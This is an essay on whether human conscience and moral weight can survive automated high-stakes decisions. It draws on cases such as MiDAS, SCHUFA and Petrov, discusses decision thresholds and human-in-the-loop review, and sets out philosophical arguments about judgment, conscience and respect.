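# Whether human conscience and moral weight can be kept in automated high-stakes decisions

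## High-stakes decisions and the human role in them

A high-stakes decision is one about a particular person that can gravely affect their life, liberty, health or livelihood. Judges, doctors, insurers, benefits officers and military commanders make such decisions, and many of them now use software that scores the person or recommends what to do. In some offices, the software's output takes effect without anyone looking at it. The argument over that practice is partly about accuracy and partly about whether a human should have to answer for such decisions.

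A prison sentence is the obvious example of a high-stakes decision in the courts. Judges in Wisconsin may consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people inside automated processes, quotes a 2016 Wisconsin ruling that COMPAS is merely one tool, which a court may follow in part and reject in part. In health insurance, an example is the refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, which the philosopher Christine Susienka discusses alongside life sentences in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026).

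Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. Crootof and colleagues recount that, without human involvement, it flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody checked, charged the people who did not reply, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong.

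For war, Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a hypothetical case. A recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat. If someone must choose the next step, that person reviews the footage, sees no weapon and leaves it there. Build the same system into a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own, and the mistake may become an attack, possibly out of radio range of anyone who could stop it. (Susienka keeps weapons apart from her own cases. A judge or a doctor usually has time to think, and already owes duties to the particular defendant or patient.)

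### From a score to an action

A prediction is an estimate of what is or will be true, such as a defendant's having a 40 percent chance of reoffending, and contains no instruction. A recommendation is a proposed action in a particular case, such as to detain, to refuse or to stop a payment. A decision is the act that changes the person's situation, as when a judge signs an order or a payment system stops paying. Calling a decision "the machine's" is shorthand for the output taking effect with no further human act. Wood and Rebera object even to this shorthand because, in their view, machines execute processes and cannot decide anything.

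Whether a person or a tool is making a decision can be harder to tell in practice than on paper. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a tool called HART, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog. The briefing uses an existing term, "quasi-automation", for arrangements in which a person formally decides but the tool's output largely determines the result.

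In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a credit score can itself be a decision. A German woman had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA passed on a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself a "decision" under EU data protection law, because lenders drew on it so strongly that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank made a decision, the agency would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had reached the score. Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the recipient uses it, which one can only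 learn by looking at what happens after the score arrives.

A threshold usually determines which estimates lead to action. In a hypothetical example, a welfare agency uses software to estimate, from each claimant's file, the probability that the claimant no longer qualifies for disability benefit. If the estimate passes the threshold, the software recommends ending the payment. It makes 10,000 such recommendations a year, and 600 of them are wrong because the claimant still qualifies under the agency's own rules. Nothing on the screen distinguishes these 600 from the other 9,400.

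Somebody at the agency chose the cut-off. Call the software's estimate *p*, the harm of wrongly ending a payment *E*, and the harm of wrongly continuing one *K*. Ending the payment is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *E*. Continuing is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected harm is *p* × *K*. Ending does less expected harm only when

*p* > *E* / (*E* + *K*).

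If cutting off a disabled person who still qualifies is nine times as bad as overpaying someone who does not, an agency should stop payments only when the probability that the person no longer qualifies is above 0.9. The cut-off would be 0.5 if the two mistakes were equally bad. An agency that picks 0.5 because it looks neutral is therefore, by this reasoning, treating a claimant's lost income as equal in importance to its own lost money. Perhaps some harms should not be put on the same scale, but an agency that rejects this reasoning still has to choose a cut-off, and any choice will favour somebody.

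Better data can help software make fewer mistakes at any given cut-off, but it cannot supply the ratio of *E* to *K*, because that ratio is a view about how much each mistake matters. Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with a skin cancer classifier, which will typically flag more harmless lesions if someone adjusts it to catch more cancerous ones. Susienka gives the example of a bank that cares more about avoiding bad loans than about assessing borrowers correctly, and so turns away some people who would have repaid. In each case someone decided who should bear the risk of error, often long before those people were assessed, and perhaps without thinking of it as a moral decision.

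### Where a person can stand

A person can take part at several points, and the invented agency could use any of them.

A caseworker could decide alone, with the score available to her. She reads the file, perhaps meets the claimant, and gives the score whatever weight she thinks it deserves. A doctor who can choose whether to consult a diagnostic program works this way, as did the Durham officers, at least officially.

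It could require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, which puts the human in the loop. Or it could let the software's recommendations take effect unless a supervisor steps in, which puts the human on the loop. The two arrangements differ when the person does nothing. Suppose the only reviewer falls ill for a week and nobody replaces her. With a human in the loop, every payment continues. With a human on the loop, about 190 people lose their payments that week, eleven or twelve of them wrongly. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can affect an individual decision as "in the loop", including supervisors, while Wood and Rebera distinguish the two. The narrower usage is better for anybody choosing between arrangements, because it separates them by what happens by default.

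The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes the debate over weapons as fixed on a choice between full autonomy and "human control". Speed makes that control difficult, because software can shorten the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to minutes or seconds. A supervisor with a few seconds has the same formal power as one with an afternoon, but far less time to consider the decision.

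People also set the rules beforehand. At the agency, people write the conditions for benefit, select the past cases the software learns from, choose the cut-off and perhaps list the kinds of claim that must never go to the software. They may never see a claimant, but they shape all 10,000 recommendations. A definition of "the loop" can easily leave them out. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which proposed that any definition of autonomous weapons should focus on how targets are selected and attacked. That definition leaves out the people who build and train systems that only recommend targets, although their work can also lead to someone's death.

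Last, a person can hear appeals. EU data protection law forbids, in principle, decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that national or EU law authorises. As the CJEU reads the law, people affected by decisions under these exceptions must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the outcome. But an appeal officer sees only the people who appeal. If 200 of the agency's 600 wrongly treated claimants appealed and all won, the wrong decisions against the other 400 would stand. The Michigan mailboxes suggest how people could end up not appealing.

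An agency can combine these arrangements, and most large ones presumably would. Choosing among them requires knowing why a person is involved. Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that lawmakers might have, including correcting errors, giving the affected person reasons, protecting that person's dignity, providing someone to hold liable, slowing the process down and preserving a job. These purposes can conflict. Catching mistakes takes time and information, which a reviewer doesn't need if their role is only to sign the decision and accept liability. Lawmakers rarely say which purposes they have in mind, and unless they do, nobody can tell whether the reviewer has succeeded.

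### Two claims and three questions

One of the two claims behind much of the dispute is that high-stakes decisions need conscience and that a person must bear their moral weight. Conscience here means the capacity to hold oneself to account for one's own act and to refuse an act one thinks wrong. Moral weight means the seriousness of the decision as its maker feels and owns it. Susienka's argument for this claim would hold however accurate the software became. She says a program can propose a sentence but cannot take responsibility for applying it to a particular defendant, and that this loss remains even if every human expert agrees the sentence was right. Solove and Matsumi (2024) focus more on what the software leaves out. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be, and that relying too much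 on what can be counted changes the nature of the decision.

The rival claim is that machines treat similar cases more consistently than people do. Two claimants with the same file should get the same answer, regardless of which official handles it or what mood that official is in. Crootof and colleagues say they generally disagree with one another about the merits of automation, but they agree that algorithms are more consistent and that humans understand context better. They warn that combining the two loses the benefit of consistency if human reviewers routinely adjust every case to its circumstances. Susienka reports that some optimists go further and wonder whether human fallibility creates a duty to hand certain decisions over to machines.

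Both claims could be true. The agency's software might treat identical files the same way while no one is accountable for what happens to either claimant. Anyone deciding how cases are handled would then have to say how much consistency they would give up to have a human decision-maker, and for which decisions.

People on both sides tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a machine can judge well, which depends on how its errors compare with those people make on the same cases. The 600 mistakes are hard to assess alone, because caseworkers deciding those 10,000 cases unaided might have made 300 or 1,500. The second is whether a person should decide even if the machine judges well. Error rates can't answer this. Susienka concludes that some decisions carry a right to a human decision, so she would still object if the agency's engineers eliminated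 all 600 mistakes. The third is whether the reviewer beside the machine really decides. Only the reviewer's conduct can show this, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when available evidence contradicts it, and because an employer can grant a power formally but withhold it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support and gave its advisers authority to override the result. The EDPS reports that the advisers had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override it, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

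Michigan shows what confusing the questions can cost. The audit showed that the software judged badly. After a class action, the state undertook to involve a person in every fraud determination, which helps only if the person really decides and decides well. Yet in the cases where a human reviewer had already taken part, 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. (That is far below 93 percent, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.)

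Definitions of oversight can hide the same confusion. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when it improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that test, a judge who weighs a case in full and then reaches the result the software proposed has added nothing, while for Susienka that judge has done the essential thing. The Max Planck Institute's *Right to a Human Decision?*, a research project on laws that require human intervention, argues that anyone who does not know why human judgment is irreplaceable cannot reliably tell when it is missing.

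Suppose the invented agency hires a reviewer to approve each recommendation, and she approves all 10,000. She is correct in 9,400 cases, or 94 percent, and would have been correct just as often if she had approved them all without opening a file.

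## What human judgment is said to require

A reviewer who approves recommendations without opening the files exercises no judgment. Most philosophers who want a person to decide ask for a sense of context, a conscience, and a grasp of what the decision will do to the person it affects, though they use different terms. Someone can have one of these qualities without the others. A caseworker may notice an odd detail in a file without caring about it, or care a great deal but miss the detail. A machine might likewise have one quality and lack the others, so each needs its own argument.

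### Context

The argument from context is at least as old as Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observed that lawmakers have to write in general terms, which will sometimes give an unjust result in a case they never pictured. He thought someone should then correct the rule by deciding as the lawmakers would have if they had known about the case. He called this correction equity and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the shape of the stone.

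Suppose the invented welfare agency ends payments when a claimant misses two medical assessments, and a woman misses both because she is in intensive care. The rule applies to her, but the people who wrote it didn't mean to cut off claimants who were too ill to attend. An official using equity would keep paying her, and could do so while still thinking the rule is a good one.

Knowing when to do this takes practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the trained ability to see what matters in a particular case and act on it. Aristotle thought people acquire it only through experience, which is why a young person can be good at geometry and not yet wise. Drawing on this tradition, Wood and Rebera argue that an experienced person mostly sees what a situation calls for without working it out from rules, and that something that matters can stop her even when she was not looking for it. They mention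 the "naked soldier", an enemy soldier found bathing or enjoying the sun. He is a lawful target, and a recognition system could correctly classify him as one while missing whatever makes people hesitate to shoot him.

The agency could improve the rule by adding an exception for hospital stays. But another claimant might miss both assessments because the letters went to the home of a husband she has fled, and a third might arrive on time and faint in the waiting room. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment rests on general principles. The Judicial Power Project's *Past, Present and Future* explains that Kant distinguished applying a known rule to a case from starting with only the case and having to find the rule. Even a known rule takes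 judgment to apply, though. Someone must decide whether fainting in the waiting room counts as missing the assessment, and any further rule for deciding that would also take judgment to apply.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used this idea against autonomous weapons. They argued that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if people could reduce it to a list of principles and program the list in. They held that people cannot do this, so no machine, present or future, can exercise moral judgment.

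### Systems that learn from cases

Their premise about programming fits older software well. Programmers built "expert systems" by turning what lawyers or doctors knew into rules that a computer could apply mechanically. According to *The 2023 Elson Ethics Lecture* (2023) at St George's House, an algorithm is mechanical in that every step is precisely determined and none requires judgment.

In machine learning, engineers supply thousands of past cases with their outcomes, and a procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit them. The philosopher John Danaher uses this point to reply to Purves and colleagues in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He argues that the programmer specifies only how to draw statistical lessons from examples, so nobody has to state the moral principles beforehand.

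Each step in such a program is still determinate, but that does not settle what the whole program can do. Physical laws may also govern every cell in a judge's brain. Wood and Rebera suggest that if these human capacities were codifiable, someone would probably have coded them by now. This inference also fails if a system can learn an ability that nobody coded. McDowell may well be right about rules, but the conclusion about machines still does not follow.

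One problem with learning from cases is that the labels depend on what the people labeling them think they are doing. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) compared labels from people asked a factual question, such as whether a dog in a photograph looks aggressive, with labels from people asked whether the same dog breaks a building's rule against aggressive dogs. People were less likely to find a violation than to report the facts that would amount to one. Models trained on the factual labels therefore judged more harshly than people applying the rule would have. Some of this gap presumably reflects equity, because people applying a rule, unlike people describing a photograph, have reason to consider making an exception.

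Rare cases are another problem. If one claimant in 10,000 is in intensive care, software trained to fit all the cases can decide hers wrongly with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

Language models, which can read ordinary prose, weaken that objection too. A model can read the woman's whole file, including the consultant's letter, even if no form has a box for "intensive care". Asked what the assessment rule is for, it will probably give a sensible answer and recommend that the payments continue, which is the result equity would give. If the hospital never wrote to the agency, the model would lack the information it needs, but so would a caseworker who only reads files. The caseworker could telephone the hospital, and an agency could also have the software send a query before it recommends anything. The case therefore seems to show a need for further inquiry, which either a person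 or software could make.

Some defenders of judgment think machines lack something more basic than facts. Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* asks why people entrust childcare to adults. A child left in charge may do everything she was told and still let a catastrophe happen, because no list of instructions covers everything that matters. An adult is supposed to keep checking whether the instructions, and even the categories behind them, still fit the situation. Brian Cantwell Smith defends a similar conception of judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, which Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, criticizes as highly idealized. That is a serious objection for anyone staffing an office, since Wood and Rebera themselves describe judgment as a finite resource that tiredness and overload use up, and say that a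 commander may need a nap once it runs out.

Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023), in *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, divide judgment into seven elements that a person has to weigh together in the case at hand: awareness of what one does not know, emotion, sense perception, lived experience, intuition, general theoretical knowledge and practical know-how. They credit machines with much of the theoretical knowledge and know-how, and with part of intuition, such as the pattern recognition a fisherman uses when he chooses a spot from wind and tide without conscious thought. They think machines lack the rest. They describe an emergency nurse who has asked the standard questions and stays alert to the possibility that a routine complaint hides something serious. An automated system, they say, uses only known data and cannot change its ultimate goals.

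This argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and parts of it are out of date. A language model can list what a file leaves out, which is at least a limited way of allowing for what one does not know, although it may also invent something to fill the gap. Sense perception seems a better candidate for what people add. A nurse, for example, can see that a patient has gone grey. But a caseworker who reads files all day has no such advantage over the software, so if perception is the reason for having a person, the agency has to arrange for the caseworker to meet the claimant.

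Jeff Malpas would probably regard all of this testing as beside the point. *The necessity of judgment* begins with Australia's automated welfare debts, known as Robodebt, and with drones that defend themselves. Malpas considers the usual reply, that better information or more complex AI will fix the flaws in such systems, and rejects the assumption that judgment is fundamentally a kind of calculation. On this view, a machine that always reached the right result would still not be judging. That may be true, but the woman in intensive care could keep her income whether or not the process counts as judgment. The distinction should concern the agency only if a person who judges does something that a correct calculation cannot do, and conscience is the usual candidate.

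### Conscience

A caseworker at the agency can show both halves of conscience, self-accountability and the power to refuse. After cutting off the woman in intensive care, she may lie awake over it and reopen the file in the morning, though nobody has complained. Or she may refuse to sign in the first place and accept the trouble with her manager. Developers train language models to decline some requests, so machines can already refuse in an outward sense. It is much more doubtful that anything in the machine holds itself to account.

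Purves and colleagues' second argument does not depend on whether anyone can write down the rules of morality. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people of an ethnic group he hates, but who obeys every law of war and kills only lawful targets. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier for whom other people's suffering is no reason to do or avoid anything. Most of us would not want an army of either, even if their conduct was faultless. Purves and colleagues argue that an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it lacks the attitudes that acting for a reason requires, so even when it does the right thing, it does not do it because it is right.

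They concede that a weapon might misidentify fewer people than a soldier does and time its actions better. They treat their objection as a strong reason against autonomous weapons but not as grounds for an absolute ban, because a large enough moral advantage could outweigh it.

Danaher's essay on Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical soldier and autonomous weapon. The soldier has sound moral judgment but is slow and misreads the field, so he picks a morally inappropriate target 20 percent of the time. The weapon cannot use moral reasons but picks wrongly only 5 percent of the time. Over 1,000 engagements, the soldier makes 200 wrongful choices and the weapon makes 50. It would be hard to justify the additional 150 to the victims' families by saying that the soldier's reasons were better. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*,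 adds that actual soldiers do not reliably act for the right reasons. He prefers a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason to troops who probably won't. In his view, reasons alone would favour human troops only if the troops were ideal, and even then the weapon might be preferable if it saved lives.

Deciding for the right reasons usually does affect results. Two caseworkers might each correctly end the same man's claim, one because the medical evidence shows he has recovered and the other because she dislikes his nationality. Nobody could tell them apart from this case, but the second caseworker will get the next one wrong if the claimant has the same nationality and is still ill. The same worry applies to software that gets the right answers by relying on something irrelevant, such as a postcode that happened to track recovery in the training data. An agency therefore has a practical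 reason to care why an answer was reached, whether or not it cares about motives for their own sake.

Isolating the moral claim requires supposing that the machine would keep deciding cases correctly. The remaining complaint is about how the decider regards the person affected. Stephen Darwall would treat this as a matter of recognition respect, the regard due to anyone simply for being a person.

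Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity could act for moral reasons without having any experiences. A traveller's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to pack a passport, but the belief need not feel like anything, and neither need wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard. If beliefs, desires and intentions can guide action without being felt, a machine with the right organisation might have them. Semler does not claim that any existing system does, and sets a demanding test for possessing moral concepts. So even if Purves and colleagues are right about today's weapons, they could be wrong that machines can never act for moral reasons.

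A more immediate difficulty for anyone who relies on a human conscience is that it may be a bad one. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses the episode in Mark Twain's novel where Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery and his conscience torments him for it. Huck reflects that Jim's owner never did him any harm, and that Jim is now talking about stealing his own children from a man Huck has never met. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether his companion is black or white, he cannot go through with it and says white. He thinks he has been weak and wicked. Bennett points out that all the reasons in the episode support Huck's conscience, and only his feeling for his friend opposes it.

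Bennett's other example is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi extermination programme on what he took to be principle. Himmler praised his officers for keeping their human feelings while they killed, and said the work would be a great burden for him. He suffered nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a divided mind. By the definitions used here, Himmler felt the moral weight of what he did, but this did not spare the people he murdered. A reviewer's conscience protects claimants only against what the reviewer can recognise as wrong, and an office that selects and trains its reviewers strongly influences what they recognise.

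Bennett thinks people can live by principles and still revise them when sympathy makes them recoil from the consequences, which he says Huck failed to see. Feelings alone are not a reliable guide. A mother who spares her screaming child the doctor's examination is acting on sympathy and may be wrong to do so. Principles also guide people when they are angry, depressed or mean. The poet Wilfred Owen was an enthusiastic soldier until he saw what gas did to people, which forced him to give up the principle that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. But Bennett does not think sympathy should always prevail, and he believes those fighting Hitler were right not to let the horrors of the war turn them into pacifists.

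Philosophers still disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. James Montmarquet holds that Huck's act was not praiseworthy, because he never believed that he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this. If Huck deserves credit, acting well does not require a correct moral belief, let alone a theory, and responding to Jim as a friend can be enough. That standard would be easier for ordinary people to meet, but probably harder for a machine, whose best evidence of moral competence is what it can say about principles.

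### Grasping the consequences

According to one common claim, only a being that can be hurt, or held to account for hurting someone, grasps what a decision does. On this view, a machine is always like a judge who knows that ten years is about 3,650 days but has no idea what ten years in prison is like. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, hold that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life. Carissa Véliz has called algorithms "moral zombies", arguing that without sentience they cannot respond to moral reasons.

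The argument from being hurt is roughly that people know what fear and pain are from the inside and so know why they count against an act, whereas a system that has only read descriptions of suffering lacks that knowledge. An objector can point out that most judges have never been in prison and that plenty of good oncologists have never had cancer. Defenders can answer that these people have been frightened, ill or confined in some lesser way and can extrapolate. That seems right, but defenders then concede that one can understand a harm by extrapolating from something else, and the dispute becomes how much of a starting point one needs.

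It also seems possible to know about suffering without caring about it. There is some evidence that psychopaths can tell right from wrong but are not moved by it. Bennett discusses the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who approved of eternal torment for sinners and expected the saved in heaven to enjoy the sight of it. Edwards could be hurt like anyone else, but this seems to have done little to make him sympathize with the people he thought would be tormented. Being vulnerable may help a person take harm seriously, but it does not guarantee that they will.

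Being answerable gives someone a motive to look. A caseworker who will have to face the claimant at a hearing has reason to read the file properly. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will sometimes err, and should therefore be able to interpret human expressions of blame and respond to them. A robot that corrected itself when people blamed it would do part of what an answerable person does. It would not lose its job or feel bad about the mistake, and whether that matters depends on whether blame is meant to improve conduct or to punish. Human reviewers are not always answerable in practice either, as when someone approves recommendations under a staff number and never learns what happened to the people concerned.

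### How people rate machines' moral reasoning

Researchers have sought evidence on part of this by asking people to judge language models' moral reasoning. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) used dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*, and had Americans compare his published advice with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. In another study in the paper, people preferred a GPT model's moral justifications to those written by a representative sample of Americans.

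Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the wording of a question could reverse their advice. At the invented agency, such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to end a payment and when asked whether to continue it. Cheung and colleagues tentatively traced the biases to the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies and may do better or worse.

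Someone rating one answer at a time could not detect this second problem, because each of the two contradictory answers may read very well. High ratings show that people find a model's moral prose persuasive, so they may follow its advice. They do not show that the advice was right, or that the stated reasons had anything to do with how the model arrived at it. The same limits apply to the ratings Appiah received. No one in these studies stood to lose an income or go to prison, so the ratings provide little evidence about conscience and none about who would answer for a mistake.

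### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there are tasks people ought not to give to computers, whether or not computers can do them. He had been appalled by the reaction to ELIZA, a simple program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed back into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists began to seriously discuss automating therapy.

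He reasoned that human wisdom comes from living a human life, with a body, a childhood and other people to care for. However intelligent a computer became, its intelligence would be foreign to the problems such a life raises. He wrote that, for now, people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise.

Weizenbaum's two arguments are in tension. The first is that computers should not sentence people because they currently lack wisdom, and a wise computer would meet that objection. He also argues that it would be wrong to let even a wise computer sentence people. If so, lack of wisdom is not the real objection, and he needs to explain what is. The most plausible explanation is that sentencing calls for someone who shares the defendant's condition.

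Weizenbaum's main opponent was John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there is nothing. Weizenbaum called the question itself a monstrous obscenity. McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), and complained that moralizing which is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse. He feared that if people condemn a line of work without saying precisely what harm it does, someone in power can use the condemnation against whatever they dislike.

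McCarthy's question looks stronger now that so much of what judges know appears in the training data of language models. But it assumes that a judge's work consists of knowing things. A judge also commits herself to the sentence, and telling a computer everything she knows would not transfer that commitment. McCarthy seems to have been right about vagueness, since "tasks that demand wisdom" does not help an agency decide whether software may handle parking fines, disability claims or both.

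Later writers share Weizenbaum's concern about what automation does to the people around it. Moser et al. (2021), in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, argue that people learn and adapt by exercising judgment, and that handing judgment over to calculation may change morality itself, perhaps irreversibly. In *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, they fear that "right" will come to mean the correct result of a calculation. Their critique is philosophical, and testing it would take a long study of people who work beside such systems.

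### Stanislav Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow where Soviet officers used satellites to watch for missile launches. The computers indicated a launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov's job was to pass warnings of attack up the chain of command, but he told his superiors that this one was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches. People often cite the episode as proof that a machine must never make the final decision on such a matter.

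Much of what Petrov did was inference. He told David Hoffman (1999), in the *Washington Post* article *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut*, that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the authorities had rushed the warning system into service and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. To use invented numbers, if the chance of an American attack on any one night that autumn was 1 in 1,000, and a real attack would begin with as few as five missiles only once in 100 times, the probability of an attack that looked like this one was 1 in 100,000. If the new system produced a false warning of this kind on one night in 1,000, a fault was about 100 times as likely as an attack. Reaching that figure takes no conscience, and engineers could have programmed the same three considerations into the system. Apparently nobody had thought to do so before Petrov needed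 them, which is roughly what McDowell would have predicted.

Petrov, however, remembered being less confident. Pavel Aksenov (2013), in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov: The man who may have saved the world*, reports that Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and was never absolutely sure the alert was false. If he was that unsure at the time, his decision depended on the relative harm of the two possible mistakes as well as on the evidence. As with the agency's cut-off for ending payments, the worse a false report is compared with silence about a real attack, the surer Petrov had to be before reporting one. A false report might have started a nuclear war. Silence about a real attack would have delayed or prevented retaliation, which could no longer have saved the people under the missiles. Anyone who thinks a false report is nine times as bad needs to be more than 90 percent sure before reporting, far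 above Petrov's 50 percent. A Soviet strategist might have set the ratio quite differently, arguing that deterrence works only if retaliation is certain.

If conscience played a part, it was most likely in that choice of ratio and in Petrov's readiness to depart from what his post required and take responsibility for doing so. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, who had learned to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm. If he was right about them, the outcome that night depended on which human was on shift, not merely on having a human in the loop. His "funny feeling" could have been an engineer's trained sense that the readings were wrong, or a reluctance to set off a catastrophe, and he may not have been able to tell which.

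It is uncertain how much depended on him, since the Soviet leadership would still have had to act on the warning for a launch to happen. The case is also famous because he was right. On 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large formation of aircraft to Lieutenant Kermit Tyler. He knew that American bombers were due from California that morning, and he told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and were on their way to Pearl Harbor.

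## Why it may matter that a person bears the decision

Susienka does not claim that people decide better than machines, so Lieutenant Tyler's mistake does not count against her argument. She argues that some decisions, such as a life sentence, affect what is most central to a person's life, and that respect for that person requires somebody to own the decision. Owning it means endorsing it for this particular person while understanding what it will do to them. In her view, a machine cannot do this, so a defendant sentenced by a machine has lost something he had a claim to, even if the sentence is right.

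### Recognition and the duties of a role

Her concept of respect comes from Stephen Darwall, who in 1977 tried to explain how people can think both that everyone deserves respect and that some people deserve more than others. He argued that the word covers two things. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements, and people can earn or lose it. Recognition respect is giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. A judge may have no esteem for a man who robbed pensioners, but she still owes him recognition respect, so she has to treat ten years of his life as mattering as much as ten years of anyone else's.

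Susienka argues that if a machine sentences a defendant, nobody has recognised him as a human being of equal worth in a vulnerable position. She considers the objection that a court with AI judges would treat all defendants the same and therefore as equals. She agrees that it would treat them the same, but answers that no defendant would have had a judge who saw him in this way.

Darwall's definition also suggests a reply that is harder to answer. The officials who choose the machine deliberate too, and they might choose it because they think every defendant deserves the fewest possible mistakes. They have then given weight to defendants as persons, though not to any particular defendant. Susienka gets more help from Darwall's later view that an account of respect needs a second-person standpoint, roughly that of people who can make claims on one another directly. A defendant can ask a judge,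 "Why are you doing this to me?", and she has to answer him. If he asks the officials who bought the software, they can only explain a policy.

Susienka thinks a machine cannot own a decision because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion, a body like ours and a share in human vulnerability. Semler would dispute some of this, at least for future machines. But Susienka also argues that even if a machine could bear the weight of a decision, we would still have to ask whether people should pass that weight to something that does not stand in the right relationship to the person affected.

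A doctor owes care to her patients because she is their doctor, and a judge owes justice and respect to the defendants in her court. If a machine takes over, someone still has these duties but no longer carries them out. Susienka therefore distinguishes her concern from the better-known one about responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

This part of the argument fits judges and doctors better than it fits some other decision-makers. It does not fit well with one of her own examples, the refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, because the person who refuses usually works for an insurer and may never have met the patient. Similarly, the caseworker at the invented welfare agency knows the claimant only through a file. In these cases her argument would have to rely on the duties that citizens owe one another, which she also mentions. Those duties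 are much less specific and do not obviously require any particular person to do anything.

Susienka also complains that a machine judges people by others who resemble them, using details such as a postcode or what their parents did. She goes too far in saying that probability gives no information about an individual case. A doctor's prognosis also relies on earlier patients, and a patient would be unwise to ignore it for that reason. Her better point is that a person deserves a judgment about his own case. A judge who hears him can at least ask whether he differs from the people he resembles on paper.

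### Carrying a decision one does not regret

A decision can weigh on the person who made it even when it was correct, and Bernard Williams's idea of agent-regret helps to explain why. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders wish it had not happened, and so does the driver, but he also has to live with being the one who did it. *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past* (2024) quotes Williams's description of this as a kind of regret "which a person can feel only towards his past actions". The driver's friends will rightly tell him that it was not his fault, but Williams thought they would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

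A judge might send a mother to prison for a killing, as the law and the evidence require. The judge would do the same again, so she does not regret it in the ordinary sense. But she may still remember the woman's children in the courtroom and know that she was the one who separated them from their mother.

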